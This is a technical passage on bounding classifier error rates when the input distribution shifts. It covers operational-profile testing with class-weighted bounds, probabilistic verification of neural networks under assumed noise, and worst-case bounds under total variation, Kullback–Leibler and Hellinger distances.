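$$R_Q = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p_i}{t_i}\,t_i\lambda_i \le S\sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i\lambda_i = S\,R_P$$

and any valid upper limit on $R_P$, multiplied by $S$, is an upper limit on $R_Q$.

### A class with six tests

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five classes and 3,000 tests without a misclassification. If the mix of classes in use is the same as in the tests, the 95% bound on the probability of misclassification is about 0.001. The fourth column of the table shows what their formula gives when one class's share of inputs rises by ten percentage points and the shares of others fall by the same total.

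| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Bound if the class gains 10 points | Same, with 300 extra tests in every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.051 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

Adding ten percentage points to a class's share of use raises the bound by a fifth if it is the most tested class, but by a factor of 51 if it is class 3, the least tested. Class 3's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, which is 51 times as large.

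The exact bound for class 3, calculated numerically, is 0.040. The approximation is 27% too high because large error rates remain plausible after only six clean tests, and $e^{-\lambda}$ is not close to $1-\lambda$ at those rates. With 234 tests, the approximation is less than 1% too high.

The bound of 0.040 is the misclassification probability of a classifier that mislabels 39% of the inputs in class 3 and no others. Such a classifier has a 5% chance of passing all six tests in that class, and the other 2,994 tests can't reveal its errors because they use inputs from other classes. The change in use raises the highest misclassification probability that the tests can't rule out, but the true probability may not have risen, since the classifier may be perfect on class 3.

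A more intuitive way to reach the 0.051 is to discard results from the 3,000 tests until the remaining ones have the same class proportions as the new use. All six tests from class 3 stay, but only about 24 of the 1,500 from class 5. This leaves 59 tests, and 3/59 is 0.051. Miller and colleagues suggested this method in 1992, and Bishop and Povyakalo later justified it.

A formula by Ehrenberger from 2013 gives a much lower figure. It multiplies $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by the sum of $p_i^2/n_i$, which amounts to sharing out the budget in proportion to each class's use. That is a possible set of error rates but not the worst one. In the example, it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.00207, apparently without the factor $\ln 20$.)

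### Similar profiles and identical ones

IEC's annex also lets engineers use records of past operation instead of tests, and pool the records of several sites if, among other things, their operational profiles are "similar". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that the two distributions have to be identical. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which a certain combination of inputs switches on. In this mode the software routinely fails to perform its critical function. The supplier's records contain no such inputs, because nobody regards maintenance as operation. A new customer's inputs match the records except that they occasionally include this combination, and the software fails.

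In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, the combination is a class with no tests. If it makes up one input in 500, the bound rises by 0.002, from 0.001 to 0.003, even though the two profiles agree on 99.8% of inputs.

The example shows that overall similarity is the wrong measure, but the profiles don't have to be identical. If no class is more than 10% more frequent in use than in the records, the bound rises by at most 10%, and an engineer can accept that. An exact match is also nearly impossible to show. Ladkin and Littlewood note that an operating system will hardly ever receive the same full sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shutdown, and they can't see how anyone would demonstrate a match.

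### Extra tests as insurance

A tester who suspects that a class may become more common can run more tests in it beforehand. If its share of use might rise by $\Delta p$, the number to add is

$$\Delta n = N\,\Delta p$$

For class 3 this is 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 extra tests. If the class rises to 10.2% of use, it has 306 tests, the same ratio of tests to use as in the original plan, and the bound stays at 0.001. If the class doesn't become more common, the extra tests don't help, because they cannot lower the bound for the expected profile.

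With class 3 covered, class 1 becomes the weak point, and the bound is 0.0023 if class 1 gains the ten points instead. (The results table lists 0.0022, but the formula gives 0.00228, which matches the factor of 2.3 in the text.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in total, keeps the bound at 0.001 for any profile where no class gains more than ten points.

The number of extra tests needed for this protection depends heavily on the number of classes. With five classes, it takes 50% more tests, but with 100 classes it would take 30,000 on top of the original 3,000.

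For very rare classes, a much smaller shift in use can make the bound too low, because even a small increase multiplies the class's share many times. Bishop and Povyakalo consider an event with an estimated probability of one in a million per demand. If the true probability is higher by one in 10,000, the bound might be too low by a factor of 100. They suggest setting a minimum number of tests per class to reduce this risk. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a bound of 0.001 with 99% confidence. The minimum protects the bound only while each rare class makes up no more than about 0.11% of use.

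If the mix of classes in use is unknown, each class needs enough tests to meet the target on its own. For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, that means about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for five classes. The bound then holds for any mix of those classes.

A less demanding precaution is to split the tests equally among the classes. With $m$ classes, each gets $1/m$ of the tests, and since no class can make up more than 100% of use, $S$ can't exceed $m$. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes such a profile at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. For relays that protect motors, the profile gives each of four protection functions a weight of 0.25 in every phase of operation. These equal weights look more like a convention than measured frequencies, but if they are wrong, the bound for any one phase is too low by at most a factor of four.

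EDF also ran more than 3,000 tests, each about a minute long, on a device that raises an alarm when strain readings change too fast. It inserted a fault, such as a broken wire, in roughly 10% of them. If such faults hardly ever happen in the plant, normal operation makes up almost all actual use but only about 90% of the tests. The bound for actual use then rises by about 11%, a small increase in exchange for about 300 tests with faults. In the first round, the device missed some changes just beyond the alarm limit because it rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. EDF changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests without a failure.

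### What changes with pictures and texts

Bishop and Povyakalo say that their classes can be any non-overlapping classes of program inputs, so the formula applies unchanged to a classifier. Its conditions are harder for a classifier to meet, however, including the requirement that testing produce no errors. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs makes about 30 errors in 3,000 tests. The 95% limit on $R_P$ is then about 1.4%, and multiplying it by 51 gives 69%, which is too high to be useful. The multiplication allows for all the errors coming from class 3, even if the tester knows that none did. Separate limits for each class, weighted by how often the class occurs in use, would give a much tighter bound.

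The tester also needs a list of classes. A nuclear plant has one, because its safety analysis already names the events that the protection system must handle, such as a loss of coolant or a control rod failure. Street scenes have no complete list, and if nobody thinks of a condition, it isn't deliberately tested and the bound isn't protected against it. Listing classes is probably even harder for text, because language, topic, length and dialect all affect how difficult a message is to classify, and they occur in many combinations. The tester can put everything else into a final class called "other", but the contents of that class are the most likely to change.

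For ordinary software, Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this problem by replacing the input classes with segments of the program's code, and $p_i$ with the number of times a typical run executes each segment. The list of segments comes from the code itself. The method doesn't help with a typical image classifier, because the network performs the same operations on every picture.

Inputs can also be grouped by how the classifier responds to them. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) divides unlabelled inputs into ten groups according to the network's confidence in its answer, or according to how unusual its internal activity is. It does this to estimate accuracy from a small number of hand-labelled examples, and it assumes that the tester already has a dataset representing operation. The advantage of using such groups as the classes in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would be that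 an operator can count how many of today's inputs fall into each group without labelling any. But a network can be confidently wrong about a kind of picture it was not trained on, so the error rate of the high-confidence group may change.

The formula requires the inputs within each class to keep their distribution, which is the condition most likely to fail for images. If a carmaker switches to a camera with slightly different colours but the shares of day, night and snow pictures stay the same, $S$ is 1 and the formula returns the old bound, although every $\lambda_i$ may have changed. New slang or a new message template could cause the same problem for a text classifier.

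Smaller classes make the condition more plausible, as they did for the weighted sum, but they also leave fewer tests in each class. With 3,000 tests split evenly over five classes, the bound rises by 5% if one class's share of use rises by one percentage point. With 300 classes, each class has only ten tests, and the same increase roughly quadruples the bound.

The last condition, a limit on how common each class can become, is easier to meet if the class is visible in the input. An operator can count night pictures or German emails in a log, but counting phishing emails is harder because someone has to establish which ones they are. Even an accurate log only describes past use, and conditions can change. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out that self-driving cars are used in a changing set of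 environments.

Adding tests to guard against a change in use also takes more work for an image classifier than for a reactor's shutdown system. The right response to nearly every simulated reactor accident is to shut the reactor down, so a computer can check thousands of tests. For pictures, as Guerriero and colleagues stress, people have to supply the correct labels by hand. To add 300 tests in heavy snow, people have to take 300 more pictures and label each one.

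## How do verified bounds depend on the assumed noise?

Labelling 300 new pictures takes work, but a single labelled picture is enough for a narrower question. If a camera adds a little random noise to a picture of a cyclist, the picture still shows a cyclist, so the analyst knows the correct label of every noisy copy. Probabilistic verification bounds the chance that such noise makes the classifier return a wrong label. The analyst takes a picture $x_0$ with correct label $c$, assumes a distribution for the noise $z$, and looks for an upper limit on

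$$R = \Pr[\,h(x_0+z)\neq c\,]$$

The reference distribution now consists of noisy copies of one picture. A small $R$ for a cyclist in daylight does not show that $R$ is small for a cyclist in snow, which is a different $x_0$. To get a misclassification probability for all pictures, the analyst would have to average $R$ over pictures drawn from the operational profile. That probability therefore depends on the profile as much as before, and also on the choice of noise.

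### A boundary three standard deviations away

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input, and the clean input is 0. The added noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier is wrong whenever the noisy input is 3 or more.

If the noise is Gaussian, the error probability is 0.135%. Uniform noise with the same variance never exceeds $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so its error probability is zero. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives 0.72%, about five times the Gaussian figure. The worst noise with this mean and variance takes the value 3 a tenth of the time and −1/3 otherwise, and gives 10%. All four figures are exact for the same classifier, and an analyst who knows only the mean and variance of the noise can't tell which one applies.

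A wrong mean or variance also makes the bound unreliable. Doubling the Gaussian's standard deviation leaves the boundary only 1.5 standard deviations away and raises the error probability to 6.7%, about fifty times the original. Moving the Gaussian's mean one standard deviation towards the boundary raises it to 2.3%. Uniform noise, which had a bound of zero, reaches 3.46 when its spread doubles, and its error probability also rises to 6.7%.

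### A region without errors

Older verification methods try to prove, without using probability, that the classifier labels every input in a region correctly, for instance every picture in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than a radius $r$. Such a proof gives a bound of zero on the misclassification probability under every noise distribution that stays inside the region. Conversely, if the misclassification probability is zero for every distribution on the region, it is zero for the ones that put all their weight on a single point, so the classifier labels every point in the region correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove a version of this for a whole set of pictures.

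The proof doesn't apply outside the region. In the one-dimensional example, a proof for inputs between −2.9 and 2.9 covers every input under uniform noise with standard deviation 1. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation falls outside that range 0.37% of the time, and without further information the analyst has to count all of those inputs as errors. If the Gaussian's standard deviation doubles, 15% of inputs fall outside the range.

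A single bad point defeats the proof, however unlikely the noise is to hit it. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, give an example with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. On average, the nearest misclassified picture was about 0.07 away in each pixel, on a brightness scale of length 1. A region of radius 0.1 will therefore usually contain an error. Yet under uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, their own method could still put the error probability below 0.1%. For someone worried about sensor noise, the failed proof is needlessly pessimistic. (An attacker would aim for the bad point.)

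### Linear bounds on the margin

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, convert worst-case proofs into probabilistic ones. A neural network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin $g(x)$ is the score of the correct label minus the score of one rival label, so the rival wins when the margin is negative. Earlier researchers had worked out how to derive, from the network's weights, a linear function that never exceeds the margin within radius $r$ of the clean picture:

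$$g(x) \ge \sum_i a_i x_i + d$$

Let $\mu$ be the value of this linear function at $x_0$. Noise changes it by $\sum_i a_i z_i$, so the classifier can choose the rival only if that sum is $-\mu$ or lower. So far the argument depends on the radius but not on the noise distribution.

The distribution comes in when Weng and colleagues bound the probability of such a low sum. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than $r$, a standard inequality by Hoeffding gives

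$$\Pr[\text{the rival wins}] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right)$$

The same bound covers many distributions. For example, uniform noise gets the same bound as noise that equals $-r$ or $r$ with equal probability. With ten labels, the analyst adds the bounds for the nine other labels to get the misclassification bound.

The formula depends heavily on the noise being independent across pixels. For a linear classifier of 784-pixel pictures that gives every pixel the same weight $a$, proving an error probability of at most 0.01% against one rival class requires a margin of about $120\,ar$. A proof against all noise within the radius would require $784\,ar$, because it can't rely on independent noise mostly cancelling out over so many pixels. If a change in lighting instead brightens or darkens all the pixels together by one random amount, uniform between $-r$ and $r$, each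 pixel taken alone has the same noise as under independent uniform noise. But the noise no longer cancels out, and a classifier with a margin of $120\,ar$ errs 42% of the time.

For Gaussian noise, the sum is also Gaussian. The analyst can calculate its standard deviation $\sigma$ even for correlated pixels. The boundary is at least $\mu/\sigma$ standard deviations away, and the one-dimensional calculation applies. However, the linear function is valid only within the radius, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues restrict the variance so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside the radius. The other 0.3% is 30 times the 0.01% error probability that they aim for in their main results. If the rule applies to each pixel separately, as the limits in their experiments suggest, a picture with 784 independently noisy pixels has at least one pixel outside the radius 88% of the time. The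 Gaussian formula is therefore an approximation, and they write it with an approximation sign.

The gain over worst-case proofs varies a lot between networks. For one small digit classifier, the provable radius grew from 0.027 with no errors allowed to 0.049 with a 0.01% chance of error. For a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs, it grew only from 0.0019 to 0.0021. Tolerating far more errors hardly helped, as the small network's radius was still only 0.053 when the label was guaranteed to stay the same just 5% of the time. At that point the linear function limits the radius, because it falls further below the true margin as the radius and the number of layers grow.

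### Drawing samples of the noise

Anderson and Sojoudi avoid the linear function. They draw noisy copies of the picture, run the network on each, and look for a set of outputs that contains all the results and lies as far as possible on the safe side of the boundary between labels. In the simplest version this amounts to taking the smallest margin among the samples. To show with confidence $1-\alpha$ that at most a share $q$ of noisy copies falls outside the set, they need

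$$N \ge \frac{2}{q}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + k\right)$$

samples, where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters that describe the set. For $q = 0.001$, 99.999% confidence and one parameter, that makes 25,026 samples. The number of pixels and the size of the network don't appear in the formula.

The method needs only samples of the noise, not a formula for its distribution, so an engineer could use noise recorded from the actual camera, with whatever correlations it has. But the guarantee covers only the sampled distribution, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers a whole family of distributions. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that real noise may differ from the samples, and that successive samples may depend on each other. They suggest their method could be adapted to cover a finite list of possible distributions.

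The result, called a certificate, is a confidence bound like the one from a test run with no failures. The zero-failure formula would require about 11,500 noisy copies without an error for the same $q$ and confidence. Noisy copies are easy to produce because they all share one label, so a confidence level of 99.999% takes little extra work.

On larger networks, the sampling method still gives useful bounds at radii where the linear function doesn't. For a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, uniform noise of up to 0.05 and a permitted error probability of 0.1%, PROVEN's lower bound on the margin is −111, which doesn't rule out errors, while the sampled bound is 34. The sizes of the margins are less reliable than their signs. At a radius of 0.01, PROVEN's lower bound is 69 and the sampled one is 37. Taking 250 times as many samples hardly changes the sampled bound, so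 the noise barely moves the margin, and the two bounds can't both be right for the same pictures and rival labels. Anderson and Sojoudi picked the rival labels at random, so the two bounds probably involve different ones.

### Sorting the inputs into boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute lower and upper bounds on the error probability that are certain to hold, apart from rounding errors. Their algorithm starts with one box that contains all inputs and bounds the network's output over it. If these output bounds show that every input in the box gets the right label, the algorithm marks the box as safe. If they show that every input gets a wrong label, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the process on the halves, taking the most probable boxes first. At any point, the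 error probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most 1 minus that of the safe ones.

Whether a box is safe depends only on the network. The noise distribution determines how much each box counts and which boxes the algorithm examines first. An analyst who keeps the list of boxes can therefore work out new limits for a new distribution without analysing the network again. (The algorithm as published needs only the running totals, so the analyst would have to save the boxes deliberately.)

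Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example, the algorithm has shown that inputs from −4 to 2.9 are safe and inputs above 3.1 unsafe, and stops there. The same boxes give these limits:

| Noise | True error probability | Limits from the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.135% | 0.097% to 0.19% |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 0.72% | 0.62% to 1.0% |
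| Gaussian, mean moved by 1 | 2.3% | 1.8% to 2.9% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | 6.7% | 6.1% to 9.6% |

The bounds in every row are correct, but those in the last row are much looser. The original Gaussian produces an input below −4 about once in 30,000 draws, so examining that region would have done little to tighten the original bounds, and the algorithm left it unexamined. The wider Gaussian puts 2.3% of its probability there, all of which is added to the upper bound.

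The method needs distributions for which a computer can calculate a box's probability exactly, including independent noise with standard formulas, mixtures, and networks of dependent variables. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues express the noise as a linear function of independent noise and treat this function as an extra first layer of the neural network. The boxes then depend on the assumed correlations, so the analyst can't simply reuse them for different correlations.

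The main obstacle is the number of inputs, since each one adds a dimension along which the algorithm can cut. The benchmarks have between one and eight inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit image. One benchmark, from an earlier tool called FairSquare, checks whether small networks treat men and women equally for each of three distributions of applicants. Where both tools finished, the median time was 4 seconds for the new algorithm and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

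More recent verifiers have improved the search without much widening the range of noise considered. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the values inside the network instead of the inputs. In tests with Gaussian noise and a required success probability of 95%, it and the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues both matched the known answers, while PROVEN failed to prove some true statements. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also calculates bounds from safe and unsafe regions. It assumes Gaussian noise throughout, on the grounds that this is the most popular model in practice, but popularity is weak evidence about the noise in any particular camera.

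### Clean surroundings for most inputs

All these methods start from a given picture. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to pictures that nobody has examined yet. Its method draws many inputs from the data distribution and records, for each one, the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A separate program, called an oracle, finds this distance.

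They then fix a confidence level and a distance, and check whether the sample contains a confident input with a label change within that distance. If it doesn't, such inputs must be rare. If their permitted probability is 0.0001 and at least 1% of all inputs reach the confidence level, fewer than $0.0001/0.01 = 1\%$ of the confident inputs have a label change within the distance. The guarantee holds with 99% probability for all combinations of confidence and distance at once, and requires 989,534 samples. For a single combination fixed in advance, about 53,000 samples would be enough under the zero-failure formula.

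The guarantee has two layers. Around each sampled input, a formal verifier used as the oracle checks every possible disturbance up to the distance, so this part needs no noise distribution. But the claim that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are fragile rests entirely on the distribution from which the inputs came. Blohm and colleagues calculate how it weakens if the true distribution differs. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then the limit becomes

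$$\frac{0.0001+\Lambda}{0.01-\Lambda}$$

This is 12% for $\Lambda = 0.001$ and reaches 100% at about 0.005, so a discrepancy of half a percentage point can make a guarantee based on nearly a million samples useless.

The oracle also checks only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a network that confidently labels every fox a dog could pass. For all the networks that classify colour photographs, and in some runs on digits, Blohm and colleagues used an attack program as the oracle. This program searches for a nearby label change but can miss one, so the first layer is no longer a proof in those cases.

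Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee in 230 runs on 40 networks. The test data violated it in 19 runs, or 8%, while the theory allows 1%. They point out that many of the violations came from particular splits of the data. They could not draw a million fresh images, so they added Gaussian noise to existing ones, and the result may not have matched the true distribution. Without the affected groups, 5 violations remain in 180 runs, or 2.8%. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

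### One network, several kinds of noise

Experiments on real networks show the same pattern as the one-dimensional example. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) compares six input distributions on a small digit classifier with 98% test accuracy. For the digit 6, the network made no errors on uniform or normal inputs, but it confused 6 with 8 on inputs from the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution.

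Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *PRBench* on networks that classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary and adversarial training under three kinds of noise. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pictures that the network mislabelled once noise was added.

| Training | Noise radius | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
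| Ordinary | 0.12 | 52.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 0.37% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| Adversarial | 0.12 | 5.2% | 8.5% | 8.7% |

Uniform noise causes the fewest errors in every row, and at the smaller radius the other two cause about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. Some of this gap may come from the size of the noise rather than its shape, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the radius but not the variance.

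The noise radius matters far more. As in the CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues, which network is better depends on the assumed disturbances. Without noise, the ordinary network gets 94.9% of pictures right and the adversarially trained one 83.8%. Assuming that noise never corrects a wrong label, these figures fall to 92.6% and 83.5% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, and to 44.6% and 79.5% at radius 0.12.

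Wang and colleagues trained a program to find harmful noise within a radius of 16/255, or about 0.06. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 97.2% of noisy pictures correctly under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise and 95.1% under Laplace noise, but only 76.3% under the noise that the program had learned. An attack on each picture separately reduced the figure to zero. Every picture therefore had a misclassified point within that radius, and a proof that the region was error-free would have failed for all of them, even though the network misclassified fewer than 3% of pictures under uniform noise.

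Wang and colleagues present the learned figure as a conservative estimate for an engineer who doesn't know the noise distribution. It is lower than the three standard figures, but it is not a guaranteed minimum, because the program may miss worse noise, as it did in their own results. The 76.3% comes from noise that could adapt to both the picture and its label, but when they restricted the noise to adapt to the label alone, the program found a distribution that left only 64.9% correct. The more flexible search could have found that distribution too, so its figure is more than eleven percentage points above the true minimum.

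## How far can the error rate rise when the distribution moves by a known amount?

An engineer who can't predict which pictures customers will take may still be willing to assume that the deployment distribution $Q$ lies within some distance, called the radius, of the reference distribution $P$. The distributions within that radius form an uncertainty set, and the engineer can calculate the worst-case risk over it. That risk depends heavily on the choice of distance measure.

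### Reducing every input to right or wrong

Under the usual measures of distance between distributions, discarding detail never moves two distributions further apart. Suppose the analyst records only whether the classifier labels each input correctly. $P$ then reduces to two probabilities, $R_P$ for wrong and $1-R_P$ for right, and $Q$ reduces to $R_Q$ and $1-R_Q$. These pairs can't be further apart than $P$ and $Q$, so the bound is the largest $R_Q$ that keeps the pairs within the known distance of each other.

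Total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability, is half the sum of the differences $|q_i-p_i|$ over regions with probabilities $p_i$ under $P$ and $q_i$ under $Q$. A misclassification is an event, so

$$R_Q \le R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the density ratio is at most $S$, no input is more than $S$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. This gives the same bound as for tested classes, $R_Q \le S\,R_P$.

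Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over inputs from $Q$:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With only two outcomes left, the property above becomes

$$R_Q\ln\frac{R_Q}{R_P} + (1-R_Q)\ln\frac{1-R_Q}{1-R_P} \le D(Q\,\|\,P)$$

No simple formula solves this for $R_Q$, but the left side increases as $R_Q$ rises above $R_P$, so a computer can raise $R_Q$ until the two sides are equal.

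Hellinger distance $\rho$ compares square roots of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1:

$$\rho^2 = \frac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2 = 1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Write $e$ for the original error rate $R_P$. The two-outcome condition is

$$\sqrt{e\,R_Q}+\sqrt{(1-e)(1-R_Q)} \ge 1-\rho^2$$

The points $(\sqrt e, \sqrt{1-e})$ and $(\sqrt{R_Q}, \sqrt{1-R_Q})$ both lie on a circle of radius 1, and the left side is the cosine of the angle between them. The worst $R_Q$ lies at the largest permitted angle, and the addition formula for the sine gives

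$$R_Q \le \left(\sqrt{e}\,(1-\rho^2)+\sqrt{1-e}\,\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\right)^2$$

An error rate of 1% can therefore rise to 5.7% at $\rho = 0.1$. Once $\rho^2$ exceeds $1-\sqrt e$, the bound is 100%.

These four bounds are the best possible if we know only $R_P$ and the distance. Each is attained by a distribution that makes every misclassified input more likely by the same factor and every other input less likely by another.

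### Four bounds for one move

Take the classifier that errs on 0.1% of day pictures, 2% of night pictures and 30% of snow pictures, and let their shares move from 90/9/1% to 60/30/10%. The misclassification probability rises from 0.57% to 3.66%. An analyst who knows only the 0.57% and one of the distances gets these bounds:

| Measure | Distance | Bound on $R_Q$ | Multiple of $R_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
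| Largest density ratio | 10 | 5.7% | 10 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.348 | 14.7% | 26 |
| Hellinger | 0.263 | 18.9% | 33 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 30.6% | 54 |

Total variation does worst because it counts only percentage points. The fall in the day share from 90% to 60% makes up half of the distance, even though this is a mild change for such a common kind of picture. In the worst case, all thirty points can go to misclassified inputs, which were very rare before. In the squared Hellinger distance, the fall in the day share makes up only 22%, and a large relative increase in something rare counts for more. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives still more weight to very large ratios, because the logarithm has no upper limit. The cap excludes such ratios altogether.

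A different move can reverse the order. Suppose sandstorm pictures rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, while all other pictures become slightly rarer. The largest density ratio is then 100, which gives a bound of 57%. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 3.6%, Hellinger distance 2.7% and total variation 1.6%. The density-ratio bound is loose here because it allows for every misclassified input becoming a hundred times more common, although only the sandstorm pictures did. All four bounds hold, so an analyst who knows several of the distances can use the smallest bound.

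In the one-dimensional example with Gaussian noise, moving the mean one standard deviation towards the boundary raised the error probability from 0.135% to 2.3%. The density ratio gives no upper bound on the new error rate here, because the ratio between the two Gaussians grows without limit far from the centre. The other measures give upper bounds of about 14% for Kullback–Leibler divergence, 25% for Hellinger distance and 38% for total variation.

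The comparison is a little artificial, since an analyst who knew the new shares and the error rate in each region would just compute the weighted sum, which is 3.66%. Distance-based bounds are useful when the analyst knows the overall error rate and little else.

### Hellinger bounds for large networks

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived their Hellinger bound for any loss that has an upper limit, using only the mean and variance of the loss under $P$. They treat distributions as vectors in a space where averages become inner products, an idea they took from quantum chemistry. For right-or-wrong loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the variance is $e(1-e)$ and their bound reads

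$$R_Q \le e + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\sqrt{e(1-e)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e)$$

Multiplying out the squared formula above gives exactly this expression.

The bound can be computed without the network's weights, so it works for networks far too large for most verifiers. Weber and colleagues applied it to language classifiers and to EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe the ImageNet result as the first useful certificate of this kind at that scale.

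Their ImageNet result is a curve of the bound against distance. EfficientNet-B7 mislabels roughly 16% of ImageNet's test pictures, and the last column below shows what the formula gives for that rate. The second column translates $\rho$ into the share of inputs someone would have to replace with inputs that $P$ never produces to reach the same distance.

| $\rho$ | Share replaced | Bound if $R_P$ is 1% | Bound if $R_P$ is 16% |
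|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 27.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 41.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 25.4% | 55.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 53.7% | 82.1% |

These figures treat $R_P$ as known. With a finite test set, the analyst can replace $R_P$ in the formula with a binomial confidence bound on it. For 50,000 pictures and 99% confidence, this raises the last column by about half a percentage point. Weber and colleagues use more general inequalities, which also cover other losses but are looser at low error rates.

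The certificate is useful in that it stays below 100%, but at $\rho = 0.2$ it already allows two errors in every five pictures. That error rate might be acceptable in a photo-sorting program but not in a braking system.

To test how pessimistic the certified limits are in practice, Weber and colleagues made 100,000 random changes to the class shares in CIFAR-10 and in Yelp, a set of restaurant and business reviews. They thinned out some classes, removed others and added unseen ones. The error rates stayed inside the limits by a clear margin. Random changes rarely hit the worst case, and the certificate also covers every other change within the same distance, including changes within a class, which label shift rules out.

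In another experiment, the bound was much tighter. The classifier had to sort handwritten digits into two groups, but in the training data one group was green and the other red, so it learned the colours. Weber and colleagues mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a share $b$ of the digits has swapped colours, the Hellinger distance $\rho$ satisfies $(1-\rho^2)^2 = 1-b$. For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the bound simplifies to $b$. A classifier that goes only by colour gets every swapped digit wrong, so its error rate is also $b$.

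### Groups hidden in the average

A capped density ratio also bounds the error rate for a subgroup of the inputs. If the group makes up a share $a$ of $P$, drawing inputs only from that group makes each of them $1/a$ times as likely as under $P$. The cap is therefore $S = 1/a$, and the group's error rate can be as high as $R_P/a$.

Suppose a filter for abusive messages errs on 1% of all messages. If a dialect accounts for 5% of messages, the filter's error rate on that dialect could be as high as 20%, which would happen if all the errors fell there. If a dialect accounts for 1% or less, the filter could be wrong on every message in it and still have an average error rate of 1%. In the picture example, the formula gives limits of 6.3% for night and 57% for snow, while the real rates are 2% and 30%.

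The formula is useful when nobody has recorded which inputs belong to which group. A tester with group labels can measure each group's error rate directly, but $R_P/a$ bounds the error rate of every group of that size without needing labels, including groups nobody has thought of.

Conversely, if the density ratio never exceeds 10, then $P$ is a mixture in which one input in ten comes from $Q$ and the rest come from some other distribution. To judge whether this cap is plausible before moving a classifier to a new town, an engineer could ask whether a tenth of the existing test pictures might pass for a random sample from there. The answer is no if the town has trams and the test pictures don't.

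### Equal error rates, equal curves

None of the bounds so far depends on where the errors lie. Two classifiers that each err on 0.57% of inputs get the same curve, even if one errs mostly on pictures of snow and the other on pictures scattered at random.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a general version of this for $f$-divergences, a family that includes Kullback–Leibler. In their setup, an adversary reweights the inputs, subject to a limit on the total divergence. With right-or-wrong loss, the adversary gains equally from every misclassified input, so only the total probability of those inputs matters. As long as the worst-case risk is below 100%, a classifier with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case risk, so choosing between classifiers by worst-case misclassification probability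 gives the same result as choosing by test error.

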